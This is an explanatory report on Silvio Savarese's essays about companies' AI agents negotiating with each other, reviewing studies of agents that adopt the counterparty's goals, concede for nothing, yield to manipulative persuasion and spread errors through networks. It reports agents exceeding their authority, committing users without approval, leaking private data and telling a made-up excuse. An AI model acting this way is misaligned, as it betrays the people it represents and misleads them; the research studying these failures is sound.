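# Silvio Savarese on business AI agents that negotiate with each other

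## What Savarese expects when companies' agents deal with each other

Silvio Savarese, a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence for business, is executive vice president and chief scientist of Salesforce AI Research. Salesforce is an American company that sells software for managing customers. It also lists him as an adjunct at Stanford University, where he was a tenured associate professor until winter 2021. Since January 2025 he has written a series of essays, several with colleagues, on what will happen when AI programs bargain with one another on behalf of companies and consumers. Salesforce sells such programs under the name Agentforce, so it has a commercial stake in the outcome.

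Here, an agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or placing orders. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Savarese discusses agent-to-agent interaction, which is an exchange between agents that serve different principals, whose interests may conflict.

In his best-known example, from Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer*, a shopper buys dress shoes for a friend's wedding, and they pinch. The shopper's agent asks the retailer's agent for a full refund, and the retailer's agent replies that store policy requires a 15% restocking fee. A competent human representative would object, or at least ask the shopper whether the fee was acceptable. The shopper's agent instead calls the fee reasonable and suggests that it should be higher. Twenty minutes later the agents agree that the shopper should keep the shoes,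 pay a 25% fee anyway and perhaps buy a second pair. Savarese calls this failure "echoing" because the agent takes on the aims of the agent it is talking to. The dialogue is an illustration, but he says the phenomenon appeared in his laboratory's tests.

The two agents in this story have conflicting interests, since every dollar of restocking fee goes from the shopper to the retailer. Agents working for the same company have no such conflict. In Salesforce's *The Agentic AI Era*, Savarese describes a customer who wants to exchange an off-season item for another size. One of the retailer's agents takes the request, another checks stock, a third works out shipping and a fourth reviews the account. An "orchestrator" agent combines their results into a single reply for a human employee to check. If the shipping agent accepts whatever the stock agent reports, it may repeat an error, but it does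 not give its company's money to a rival.

He contrasts this with a car rental. The customer's agent looks for the best price and value, while the rental company's agent tries to sell extras without driving the customer to a competitor. That requires negotiating skill, a way to check the other side's claims, and a way to resolve disputes. Savarese uses musical terms for the stages, calling a single specialised agent "monophonic", the team inside a company "polyphonic", and dealings between companies "ensemble".

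### The essays from 2025 to 2026

*The Agentic AI Era*, which Salesforce posted on 7 January 2025, introduced those stages and called for rules of engagement that all companies' agents would accept, much as banks have common rules for transferring funds. 新浪网's *李飞飞丈夫、Salesforce首席科学家撰文：「AI agent黎明」之后，我们期待些什么？*, published on 22 October 2026, is an edited Chinese translation of that essay.

After Agentforce 3 launched in June 2025, Savarese published Salesforce's *Taming the ‘Agentic Wild West’*, which forecast how the rules for agents' messages would develop. He wrote *The A2A Semantic Layer*, published later that year, with Adam Earle, who leads the Salesforce team that studies echoing, and a colleague who signs only as Sarath. It added the shoe return and a list of six problems that agents must overcome before they can negotiate reliably.

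In March 2026, *Fortune* published an op-ed by Savarese and Salesforce's chief legal officer. It shifted the argument from technology to trust between competitors, using a nineteenth-century bank clearing house as its model. Sabastian Niles was chief legal officer that month, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *A Conversation with Sabastian Niles on the Legal Profession* (2026). AllMind's digest for investors, *The 19th century banking problem that AI hasn’t solved yet*, has the same title as the op-ed and identifies four proposals in it. Salesforce's *The New AI Trust Architecture*, a shorter version for executives published between March and July 2026, reorganizes the material into five requirements.

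*When Agents Meet* (4 December 2026), the most recent essay, adds simulations in which agents try to persuade one another and haggle over a car. It is by Pranav Narayanan Venkit, Chien-Sheng Wu, Shafiq Rayhan Joty and Savarese, in that order.

At the start of 2025, Savarese thought agents mainly lacked a common protocol, meaning an agreed set of rules for exchanging messages. By 2026, he wrote that engineers were building the protocols, but competing firms still had no reason to trust each other's agents.

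### Three phases, and what the comparison can bear

The forecast in *Taming the ‘Agentic Wild West’* begins with a scene from 1981, in which a university researcher spends hours trying to reach another institution's data and fails because the two networks follow different rules. TCP/IP, a common set of rules for passing data across networks, ended that isolation. Savarese expects agents to develop in a similar way, over three phases, and he also compares their development to the history of programming languages.

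In the first phase, agents can do little more than prove who they are and exchange simple messages and commands. Savarese compares this to assembly language, in which a programmer spells out a computer's most basic instructions. Each new connection between two companies needs custom work. The shopper's agent could identify itself and submit an order number, but the retailer's engineers would have to write new code for anything more.

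In the second phase, agents can also describe their goals, limits and fields of competence. Savarese gives the example of an agent that announces it can handle bulk discounts but must pass orders above $50,000 to a human. A retailer's agent could likewise state at the outset whether it is allowed to waive a restocking fee. This phase is comparable to the specialised internet protocols for email and web pages, which run on top of TCP/IP, and to languages such as C++ and Java, which spare programmers from writing elementary instructions. In 2025 Savarese thought agent protocols were just entering this phase.

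In the third phase, agents negotiate, working out what their words mean as well as what each side wants. He likens this phase to the World Wide Web, whose links connected separate documents into a whole. *The A2A Semantic Layer* describes how one company's agent may use "firm price" for a final figure while another's treats the same words as an opening bid. Similarly, when the shopper's agent in the shoe return calls a 15% fee reasonable, it may be accepting the fee or only making small talk, and the two companies need a shared rule to tell which.

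The internet comparison supports the first two phases better than the third. TCP/IP spread because the people running the computers at both ends of a connection wanted the data to arrive. Programming languages are an even easier case, since they involve no other party whose interests oppose the programmer's. But a retailer may profit from being vague about its fees. Savarese recognizes part of the difficulty when he notes that designers have never before written communication standards for things that reason and plan. That is a reason to doubt that the third phase will follow from the second as the web followed from TCP/IP.

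He also predicts that agents will stop using natural language with each other and exchange structured data instead. If so, some of the failures he describes may be temporary, because the agents in the shoe return make their mistakes in ordinary, polite English. Structured data would not prevent all of them, however, since an agent can also concede too much when filling in a form.

### What the two existing protocols do

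Two open protocols already cover the lower part of this scheme. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Savarese compares it to a USB-C port because an agent that supports it can use any compatible source without custom code. In the shoe return, the retailer's agent might use MCP to look up the order and read the returns policy.

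The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, connects one agent to another. Google launched it in 2025 with the support of Salesforce and some 50 other technology firms. Zenity's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, a guide from a security company, lists its five building blocks, and the shoe return shows how they fit together:

1. The shopper's agent reads the retailer's Agent Card, a machine-readable description of what the retailer's agent can do and how to reach it.
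2. It sends a Message that asks for the refund. The content travels in one or more Parts, such as a line of text or a photograph of the receipt.
3. The retailer's agent opens a Task, a record of the job that lets both sides follow its progress.
4. When the work is done, the retailer's agent returns an Artifact, for instance a shipping label or a refund confirmation.

All of this runs on ordinary web standards, which makes it easy to adopt. A2A also lets agents exchange results and information about their abilities without seeing each other's instructions, memory or tools. A retailer needs that secrecy because it would not want a customer's agent to read the lowest fee it is willing to take. However, the shopper's agent then has to deal with an agent it cannot inspect.

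Neither protocol establishes whether the restocking fee is really store policy, whether the retailer's agent has authority to waive it, or when a friendly remark becomes a binding agreement. Neither can ensure that the shopper's agent acts in the shopper's interest. Every message in the disastrous shoe return could be valid under A2A. Savarese agrees, writing that A2A lets agents exchange messages but leaves negotiation, verification and trust unsolved.

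### How the forecast stands in December 2026

*The A2A Semantic Layer* contains Savarese's one dated prediction about bargaining. He wrote that negotiation between different organisations' agents "isn’t a 2025 issue" but would arrive "in the next couple of years", which most naturally means by about the end of 2027. Salesforce did not yet sell this capability. It was then piloting a feature called Connected Agents, which coordinated agents within a single organisation.

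Personal agents that shop have arrived quickly. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported in September that Meta's Muse can browse, choose and pay on a shopper's behalf. *Trust Me, I’m an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Meta told investors shopping was the most common use of Muse so far and purchases averaged more than $200. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September for its Pro subscribers and opened them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. Plus users in the United States also gained Wallet, a feature for completing purchases inside ChatGPT, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). A Chinese news report, *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (凤凰网, 2026), describes the safeguards: the user checks the item, total and card for each purchase and confirms with a face scan or fingerprint, while the merchant keeps control of its prices.

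An agent buying from a shop picks from what is on offer and pays the listed price. In bargaining, the price or terms depend on what the two sides' agents say to each other. Muse's dealings with Walmart are the first kind. According to *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026), Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. A better negotiator in Muse's place would have little to negotiate over.

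Amazon went further. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that it blocked Muse from its store in September, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove the site from the assistant altogether. By late November the companies were discussing an end to the blockade, and Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, identified advertising and search as the main issues. Savarese's phases are stages of technical progress, and a dispute over who controls the customer does not fit neatly into any of them. It looks more like the closed commercial networks of his 1981 scene, except that a common protocol would not by itself give Amazon a reason to let Muse in.

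One example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is closer to the shoe return. A television drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The user's Dot notices, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Savarese's story also begins with a personal agent asking a retailer for money back, but OpenAI's example has no retailer's agent that answers with a fee.

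Muse has also handled messages for people selling second-hand goods. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes the case of Matt Robb, a Toronto man selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse answered a buyer and arranged a pickup while Robb was out. Robb had expected to approve any visit first, and the buyer left empty-handed after waiting about 20 minutes. The case shows an agent making a commitment that its user thought was his to make, though it doesn't test how agents bargain with each other, because the buyer was human.

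Some people in the industry say bargaining has already begun. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents already negotiate terms on behalf of real people. On 3 December, Joseph, Venkit and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* that autonomous agents now talk directly to business agents, and introduced a Salesforce security product for those conversations. They open with a test in which Muse disclosed strangers' bank balances during a chat about fishing. This was a serious leak, but it didn't involve a business's agent.

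Salesforce's descriptions of agents at work also call for some caution. A company video shows hospital patients in Chicago booking appointments through Agentforce, but Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Touts AI Promise Over Reality in SaaSpocalypse Fight* (2026) reported that callers in May 2026 reached a keypad menu and human schedulers.

Savarese's own group was more careful the next day. In *When Agents Meet*, Venkit and colleagues name Dots and Muse as assistants moving into everyday commerce, but set their opening scene, in which a buyer's agent talks to the sales agents of three car dealers, in "the near future". That seems to fit the evidence better. Two years after the first essay, shopping agents are widely used, but the case for live bargaining between companies' agents rests mostly on general statements from people with standards or products to promote. The prediction still has about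 a year to run. Whether it comes true may depend on reliability. The same Chinese report on Dots cites a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, drawn from more than 10 million real interactions, on which the most advanced models failed over a third of the time.

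## Agents that forget whom they represent or bargain badly

In the shoe return, the shopper's agent gives away its client's refund although nobody has threatened or tricked it. Savarese blames training. AI companies build chat models to keep users happy, so the models are helpful, wordy and inclined to agree. This does little harm when a model deals with a human who has their own aims, but two agreeable models keep answering agreement with more agreement. Adam Earle calls this a "fantastic feedback loop" in Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer*, and an agent caught in it stops serving its principal. Savarese compares the models to improv performers who answer every line with "yes, and…", when the job calls for a diplomat who knows when to hold firm.

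He concludes that businesses cannot solve the problem by buying more sophisticated models, because the fault lies in the architecture, not in computing power. This is his main reason for wanting a semantic layer on top of the message protocols. Later in the same essay he softens the claim a little, writing that there is also much room to improve how models deal with other agents.

The shoe return combines three failures that can also occur separately, and Savarese or his colleagues have studied each of them. An agent may lose its role, which is called echoing. An agent may also keep its role but concede for nothing, for instance by accepting the fee on the shopper's behalf without asking for anything in return. Or two agents may exchange fluent messages from which neither learns anything.

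### Losing the role

In *Echoing*, which Savarese co-wrote, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate over hotel rooms, cars or business supplies. Each agent had its own tools, private instructions and a private statement of what to value, and saw only the other agent's messages. The team paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with each of three sellers, for 66 configurations, and ran over 2,500 conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether either agent had used language or made decisions that belonged to the other side. People who checked 150 of the conversations agreed with its verdict 91.1% of the time.

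Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model. In one hotel booking, the customer's agent started to talk like the hotel's agent and put together a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, so shorter exchanges were safer.

About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction. A company that counted only completed deals would therefore miss the problem. However, the team looked for echoing only in the completed conversations, so the figure does not show whether echoing makes a deal more or less likely.

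These results establish that agents lose their roles. They are weaker evidence that mutual agreeableness is the reason, because every conversation was between agents, with no human partners for comparison. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. The team suspects that they drift into the seller's role because it is more familiar, since training data contain many more examples of the company's side. But the comparison is uneven, because the team tried many more models as customers than as sellers, and the model that echoed most never played a seller.

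Echoing was also rarer when the agents played a doctor and a patient. Only GPT-5 (2%), Google's Gemini 2.5 models (15% to 18%) and the smaller of two Llama models from Meta (30%) echoed at all. The team guesses that a clear difference in authority keeps the roles distinct.

### Whether a better model cures echoing

The results support Savarese if a better model means one that reasons for longer. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for other models. The rate was nearly the same at low (32.7%), medium (32.8%) and high (32.9%) reasoning effort.

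The choice of model made a far larger difference. GPT-5 echoed in 2% to 10% of conversations, depending on what the agents were trading, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64% to 73%. Size does not explain the gap, since the small Llama model, which averaged 11.5%, did better than many larger ones. Shekkizhar and colleagues point to training data and the later stages of training. A company that replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5 would have removed most of the echoing without any new protocol, so Savarese's claim seems too strong.

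Stronger instructions helped less. The team told some of the customers' agents that they represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue, but the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 60%. Reminding agents of their roles every few turns made the conversations disordered.

A simple form worked best. Each agent had to enter its role in one field and its message in another, and echoing fell to 9%. The team applied this only to GPT models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, because the Gemini models could not combine such forms with tools. The 9% therefore excludes the worst performer and is not comparable with the 70%.

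An outside group found a more complete fix. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus play people seeking advice and their advisers. When the agents' memory was an ordinary transcript, human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. The researchers then relabelled the transcript for each agent, marking every earlier line as its own or its partner's, and the reviewers found no echoing in any of the nine pairings.

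This suggests that some echoing happens because a model loses track of who said what. That may not explain Savarese's results, since his team already kept a separate history for each agent. The finding does support him in one respect, because Luo and Laban solved the problem without changing the models. Their work also gives a reason for caution about automated judges, because their judge, another language model, still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations in which people saw nothing wrong.

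### Keeping the role but conceding for nothing

A dealer who learns that a buyer badly wants a luxury interior can offer it in return for a higher price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), which Savarese also co-authored, tested whether agents make this kind of trade.

Two agents, both running the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, interior and warranty. Each agent had private weights for the importance of each term, drawn at random for every trial. A contract's utility to an agent was the weighted sum of its terms. The agent's score was (U − d) / (M − d), where U is the utility of the deal, d that of the worst contract the agent could accept and M that of its ideal contract. The worst acceptable contract therefore scores 0 and the ideal scores 1.

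In some trials, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. There were 100 trials in each condition.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller apparently used the list to please the customer. The buyer's gain is more than three times the standard error of the difference, but the seller's loss is less than twice, so it is more certain that the list failed to help the seller than that it hurt. A repeat with another model, DeepSeek-R1, fits this reading, with the buyer gaining 0.070 and the seller losing only 0.016.

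The agents had understood the list. By the middle of a negotiation, roughly 70% of the priorities that informed agents named in their written reasoning were correct. But they did not charge for their concessions. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. On average, sellers that gave way on the model or the interior got a price within $1,000 of what other sellers got.

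The final price correlated much more strongly with the first price either agent named than with how much the agents cared about price. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number heard. An agent that opens with an extreme price might therefore do well even if its reasons are poor. The team did not assign opening prices at random, so this strong correlation does not prove that opening prices caused the final ones.

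Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force proper trades with a template that made both agents write down, before each offer, something to give, something to ask for and a package combining the two. Among informed agents, failed deals rose from 13% to 20%, and the agreements came no closer to efficiency, the point at which neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The template did not help because a proposal that made sense on its own could undo the one before it. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in, and the seller replied with its own trade, which included accessories but put the trade-in back at $5,000.

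Failed deals rose from 13% to 22% when only the seller had the list, but what looks like the same baseline, with no lists and no template, had a failure rate of 5% in the template experiment. If two runs of the same set-up can differ by eight points, a nine-point difference means little. With DeepSeek-R1, the rate went from 11% to 10%.

The scoring may also partly explain the buyer's lead in every row. The seller's ideal price was $55,000, $10,000 more than any buyer could pay, while the buyer's ideal was only $5,000 below the least a seller could accept. Every agent's prompt stressed that reaching a deal was important, which would encourage concessions. Informed agents gave away for free what the other side valued, even though they were also instructed never to do so.

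Customers' agents were more likely to echo, whereas in the car sales the sellers conceded more. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and measured different things. But they are evidence against any simple rule that agents favour the business or the customer. In the shoe return, a retailer's agent built on Qwen3 might have waived the fee once it learned how much the shopper minded.

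### How models from 2026 bargain

Neither echoing study included current models, but several groups have tested recent ones on bargaining. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models haggle over a single price with a simulated opponent that followed fixed rules. Because the opponent was not a second agreeable model, any softness came from the model under test. All but the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, closed more than 90% of the possible deals. The models varied much more in their share of the available gain, which is the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would take. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69%, GPT-5.5 61% and GPT-5.4 53%.

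Every model did worse when the opponent's wording hinted at its attitude than when the wording was neutral. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to warm messages that prompted needless concessions. This is the best evidence that Savarese's premise about agreeable training still holds for recent models. But the effect was small, at 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the available gain, and it shrank when the researchers used real Amazon prices.

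Their results on using information about the opponent are more encouraging than those from the car sales. When told the opponent's true limit, urgency and stance, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 both did at least as well as a strategy the researchers had computed as the best available. This shows that some newer models can profit from knowing the other side's position. It does not refute Cosentino and colleagues, because a limit on a single price is easier to exploit than a ranking of ten terms.

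Other tests also find large differences between models:

- In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bargained with simulated suppliers, on a scale where accepting the first quote scores 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 0.596. Scores varied about four times as much between models as between types of supplier.
- In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 earned more as a buyer than the smaller GPT-5-mini did against the same seller, and it conceded less when it was selling.
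- In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash made the largest concessions of any buyer and kept the smallest share of the gain, 24.3%. This is the model that echoed most in Savarese's study, so the two failures may have a common source in its case.

A better bargainer may still miss what both sides want. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues ran 160 negotiations over five issues, including one on which both sides wanted exactly the same outcome. The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but 76.6% of those deals missed that outcome. Choosing a deal at random from those acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on that issue. Unlike in the car sales, neither side gained from the other's mistake.

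### Talking without exchanging anything

The evidence for the third failure comes from Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) analysed 3.5 million Moltbook comments from three weeks in January and February 2026 in *Interaction Theater*. Savarese was not an author, but he cites the study in Salesforce's *The New AI Trust Architecture* as a sign of what happens when agents interact without coordination.

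The essay's main figure is that 65% of comments "added nothing to the posts they replied to", but this is based only on shared words. For a sample of about 50,000 comments, the researchers compared the words in each one with the words in the post above it and in ten random posts. In 65% of cases, the comment had no more in common with its own post than with the random ones. A comment can be relevant without repeating a post's words, and when the researchers compared meanings, 29% of the comments that shared no words with their post were related to it. The essay also mentions 78,000 agents, but that is the number of profiles in the data, and only 22,651 agents wrote the comments.

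Even so, most of the material was poor. A language model that rated 2,000 comments classed 28% as spam, 22% as off topic and only 13% as substantive. The researchers chose generic-looking comments for three-quarters of that sample, so the share of substantive comments on the whole site is probably somewhat higher.

The study provides little evidence about bargaining. Moltbook's agents had no common task, and their owners may have wanted some of them to post advertisements. The study also had no comparison group of agents working under coordination rules, so its data cannot show that rules would have helped. One result even suggests that negotiating agents might engage with each other more than Moltbook's agents did, because negotiating agents always reply to each other. Only 5% of comments on Moltbook were replies to another comment, but these were much more likely to take up what the other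 agent had written. Of these replies, 27% shared no words with the comment they answered, against 56% for comments made directly on a post. Shekkizhar and Earle caution that the agents that reply may just be the better ones.

### When one side has the better agent

If models differ this much, the person with the weaker model should lose money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. Sixty-nine employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people were broadly satisfied. One agent confused its identity and excused a late reply with a story about moving into a new home.

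Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for research. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, then its strongest. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. People rated both models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other preferred their Haiku results. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect.

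Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that stronger models are worth paying for, and the participants were its own volunteers. But Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a study by university researchers. Buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have in an even match, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. Some agents also ignored their instructions. One agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. The agent had no authority to spend that much, which makes this a different failure from echoing or making a bad trade.

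The largest experiment on the subject gives only mixed support for making agents less agreeable. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited 278 people to write instructions for negotiating agents and ran 180,098 negotiations between those agents. A language model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness).

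Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In the negotiations that ended in a deal, however, they earned fewer points than cold agents, and dominant agents earned more. Agreeableness thus has the drawback Savarese describes, but also a benefit he leaves out. Which matters more depends on how much a failed negotiation would harm the principal. A shopper who can return the shoes to another branch has less to lose by using a tough agent than one whose return period ends that evening.

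Warmth in this sense is a way of pursuing the principal's goals. An echoing agent has stopped pursuing them, so the competition's results do not justify what happened in the shoe return.

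## Manipulation and errors that spread from agent to agent

An agent that concedes too easily can lose money to an honest counterpart, and Savarese expects some counterparts to be dishonest. In Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer*, he compares agreeable agents to a child who takes candy from strangers and warns that bad actors will deliberately exploit the agents' training.

Savarese does not define manipulation, but in most of his examples one agent steers another by exploiting a weakness, usually its eagerness to please, instead of giving it good reasons. *When Agents Meet* opens with an assistant that goes looking for a sedan under $35,000 and comes back recommending a Tesla Model 3. If a dealer's agent won it over by pointing out a real advantage, such as a longer warranty, that was honest persuasion. If the dealer's agent wore it down with flattery, that was manipulation, which often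 involves lies but can also be done with true statements. Venkit and colleagues write that the line between merchandising and manipulation needs clear governance, but they don't say where that line is.

The first of three tactics Savarese names is false urgency, as in "This price expires in 5 minutes!" The invented deadline keeps the buyer from comparing offers. Software could query a dozen other sellers in five minutes, so the tactic should work less well on agents than on people, but Savarese expects an agreeable agent to give in anyway.

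A seller's agent can also collect confidential information by asking friendly questions, for example by saying it needs some background to make a fair offer. The damage depends on what leaks and to whom, since some agents profit from knowing an opponent's price limit, while others gain nothing from a list of the opponent's priorities.

In the last case, an agent lies to a hospital about complying with HIPAA, the American law that protects health records, and the hospital's agent cannot check the claim. Savarese treats this as a verification problem, separate from the other two. A less agreeable hospital agent could refuse to deal, but it still could not tell whether the claim was true.

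### What persuades a single agent

Savarese gives no measurements of these tactics. The closest measurements are in *MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Venkit and Wu, who wrote *When Agents Meet* with Savarese, are co-authors. *MMPersuade* uses 450 scenarios, divided equally between sales, attempts to change opinions or habits, and misinformation. In one sales scenario, Tom buys his coffee at Starbucks and Jerry wants him to try a local café. Six models that can read images played Tom, while Jerry's messages followed a script that did not adapt to the replies.

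Three of the appeals they tested resemble the tactics Savarese describes. In sales scenarios with text alone, appeals to reciprocity, the urge to return a favour, averaged 3.65 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 2.95 for scarcity and 2.85 for authority. False urgency is an appeal to scarcity, and promising a fair offer in return for some background is an appeal to reciprocity, so the promise may be more dangerous than the false urgency. But the models were choosing between products, not guarding secrets. Authority's low score may understate the danger of false compliance claims, because appeals to credibility were among the most effective in the misinformation scenarios.

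The study mainly aimed to compare words with pictures. Each message came as text alone, as text with a written caption describing an image, or as text with the image itself. The score was P / T, where T is the turn at which the model first gave in and P, between 0 and 1, is how strongly it then favoured the persuader's option. A model that agreed at 4 out of 5 on the second turn would score 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, and one that never gave in would score 0.

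| Model | Sales: text | Sales: caption | Sales: image | Misinformation: text | Misinformation: caption | Misinformation: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.278 | 0.359 | 0.453 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.205 | 0.318 | 0.436 | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.186 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.073 | 0.150 | 0.214 | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.193 |
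| Llama 4 Scout | 0.243 | 0.313 | 0.354 | 0.096 | 0.170 | 0.273 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.208 | 0.241 | 0.304 | 0.101 | 0.197 | 0.331 |

Images worked better than text for every model, as Venkit and colleagues report. They put the gain in sales at about 17%, but the average score in these results rose from 0.18 to 0.32, an increase of 77%. The 17% may come from a revised version of the study, *Seeing is Believing?*, which tracks a model's function calls as well as its replies.

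According to the essay, describing a misleading image in words made models more cautious. In the 2025 results, however, captions made five of the six models easier to mislead, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro became harder to mislead. The abstract of the revised version matches the essay, so the finding seems to depend on how the researchers measured persuasion.

The 2025 results only partly support Venkit and colleagues' further claim that stronger models are more vulnerable to visual manipulation. With misleading images, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick did worse than their weaker counterparts, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Flash. With sales images, the stronger model of each pair was harder to persuade. *Seeing is Believing?* similarly concludes that more capable models resist benign persuasion but yield more to adversarial images. A buyer would therefore have reason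 to want a stronger model for ordinary sales pitches, but could not rely on it to resist faked evidence. All six models are older than those in use at the end of 2026.

Outside research has found risks in both images and text. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep) found that optimized edits to images changed which option leading models chose, and *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) found that images made models more likely to pass on false news. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with clear images and misleading text, and found that the models often accepted the text. Their performance fell by 48.2% on average after one round of conversation. Companies that test only with text therefore miss some of the risk.

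The essay leaves out a result from *MMPersuade* that matters especially for shopping agents. Tom was a character with his own tastes, but an agent is supposed to follow its principal's. When Qiu and colleagues told three of the models to act as assistants and keep strictly to the user's preference, images no longer gave the persuader an advantage over text with GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick, though they still did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

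### How a mistake becomes a cascade

The damage described so far stops with the agent that gave in. A cascading error spreads further because later agents adopt it and build on it. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with hallucinations, the false or unsupported claims that language models produce. One agent's output becomes context for the next, which revises it and passes it on.

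Savarese describes two ways this can happen. In the first, agents get stuck and don't ask a human for help, which leads to costly mistakes or long deadlocks. He thinks a single uncertain agent that can turn to its own human is "a solved problem", and that the difficulty arises when two agents represent opposing parties and both lack the information to continue. That seems too optimistic about single agents. Muse arranged a pickup that its user in Toronto had expected to approve first, and this error didn't depend on a second confused agent.

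His most dramatic example is a $500 billing query that grows into compliance failures across whole healthcare systems. He blames agents that lose track of their objectives, so the case is closer to echoing than to a failure to ask for help. He doesn't describe the steps in between, but a patient's agent might accept the wrong treatment code to settle the bill, the hospital's agent might file the code as confirmed, and an insurer's agent might rely on it when judging later claims. A person who saw the first disagreement could have prevented the later errors.

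The second route is what Venkit and colleagues call secondary persuasion, in which one agent persuades another, which then repeats the argument to others without being instructed to. Those agents receive the error along with reasons to believe it, from an agent that has no obvious stake in it.

### One persuader in a network

The evidence for secondary persuasion comes from *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a study from UCLA and Salesforce AI Research. The researchers copied the pattern of who follows whom from five small Twitter networks and placed an agent at each network's 18 to 42 positions. One persuader argued for a policy, such as a carbon tax or compulsory voting, and in half the runs a second persuader argued against it. The researchers ran 4,400 simulations, using 55 policy statements and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) and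 running each combination twice.

Each simulation lasted ten rounds. The persuader acted first, and the other agents then read a feed of up to ten posts with their replies. They could post, comment, repost, like or do nothing, among other options. After every round the researchers asked each of these agents how far it agreed with the policy, on a seven-point scale. They did not rely on a single answer, but read the probability pₖ that the model gave to each option k and computed a belief score:

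b = Σ pₖ (k − 1) / 6

An agent scores 0 if it is certain to answer "strongly disagree", 0.5 if it is certain to answer "neutral" and 1 if it is certain to answer "strongly agree".

According to *When Agents Meet*, a single persuader "shifted entire networks". In the four sparser networks, 69% to 83% of agents, depending on the model, moved towards the persuader by at least 0.10. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% did. The researchers think messages among the other agents outweighed the persuader's influence there. A simpler explanation is that nearly all the agents in that network began in agreement and had little room to move.

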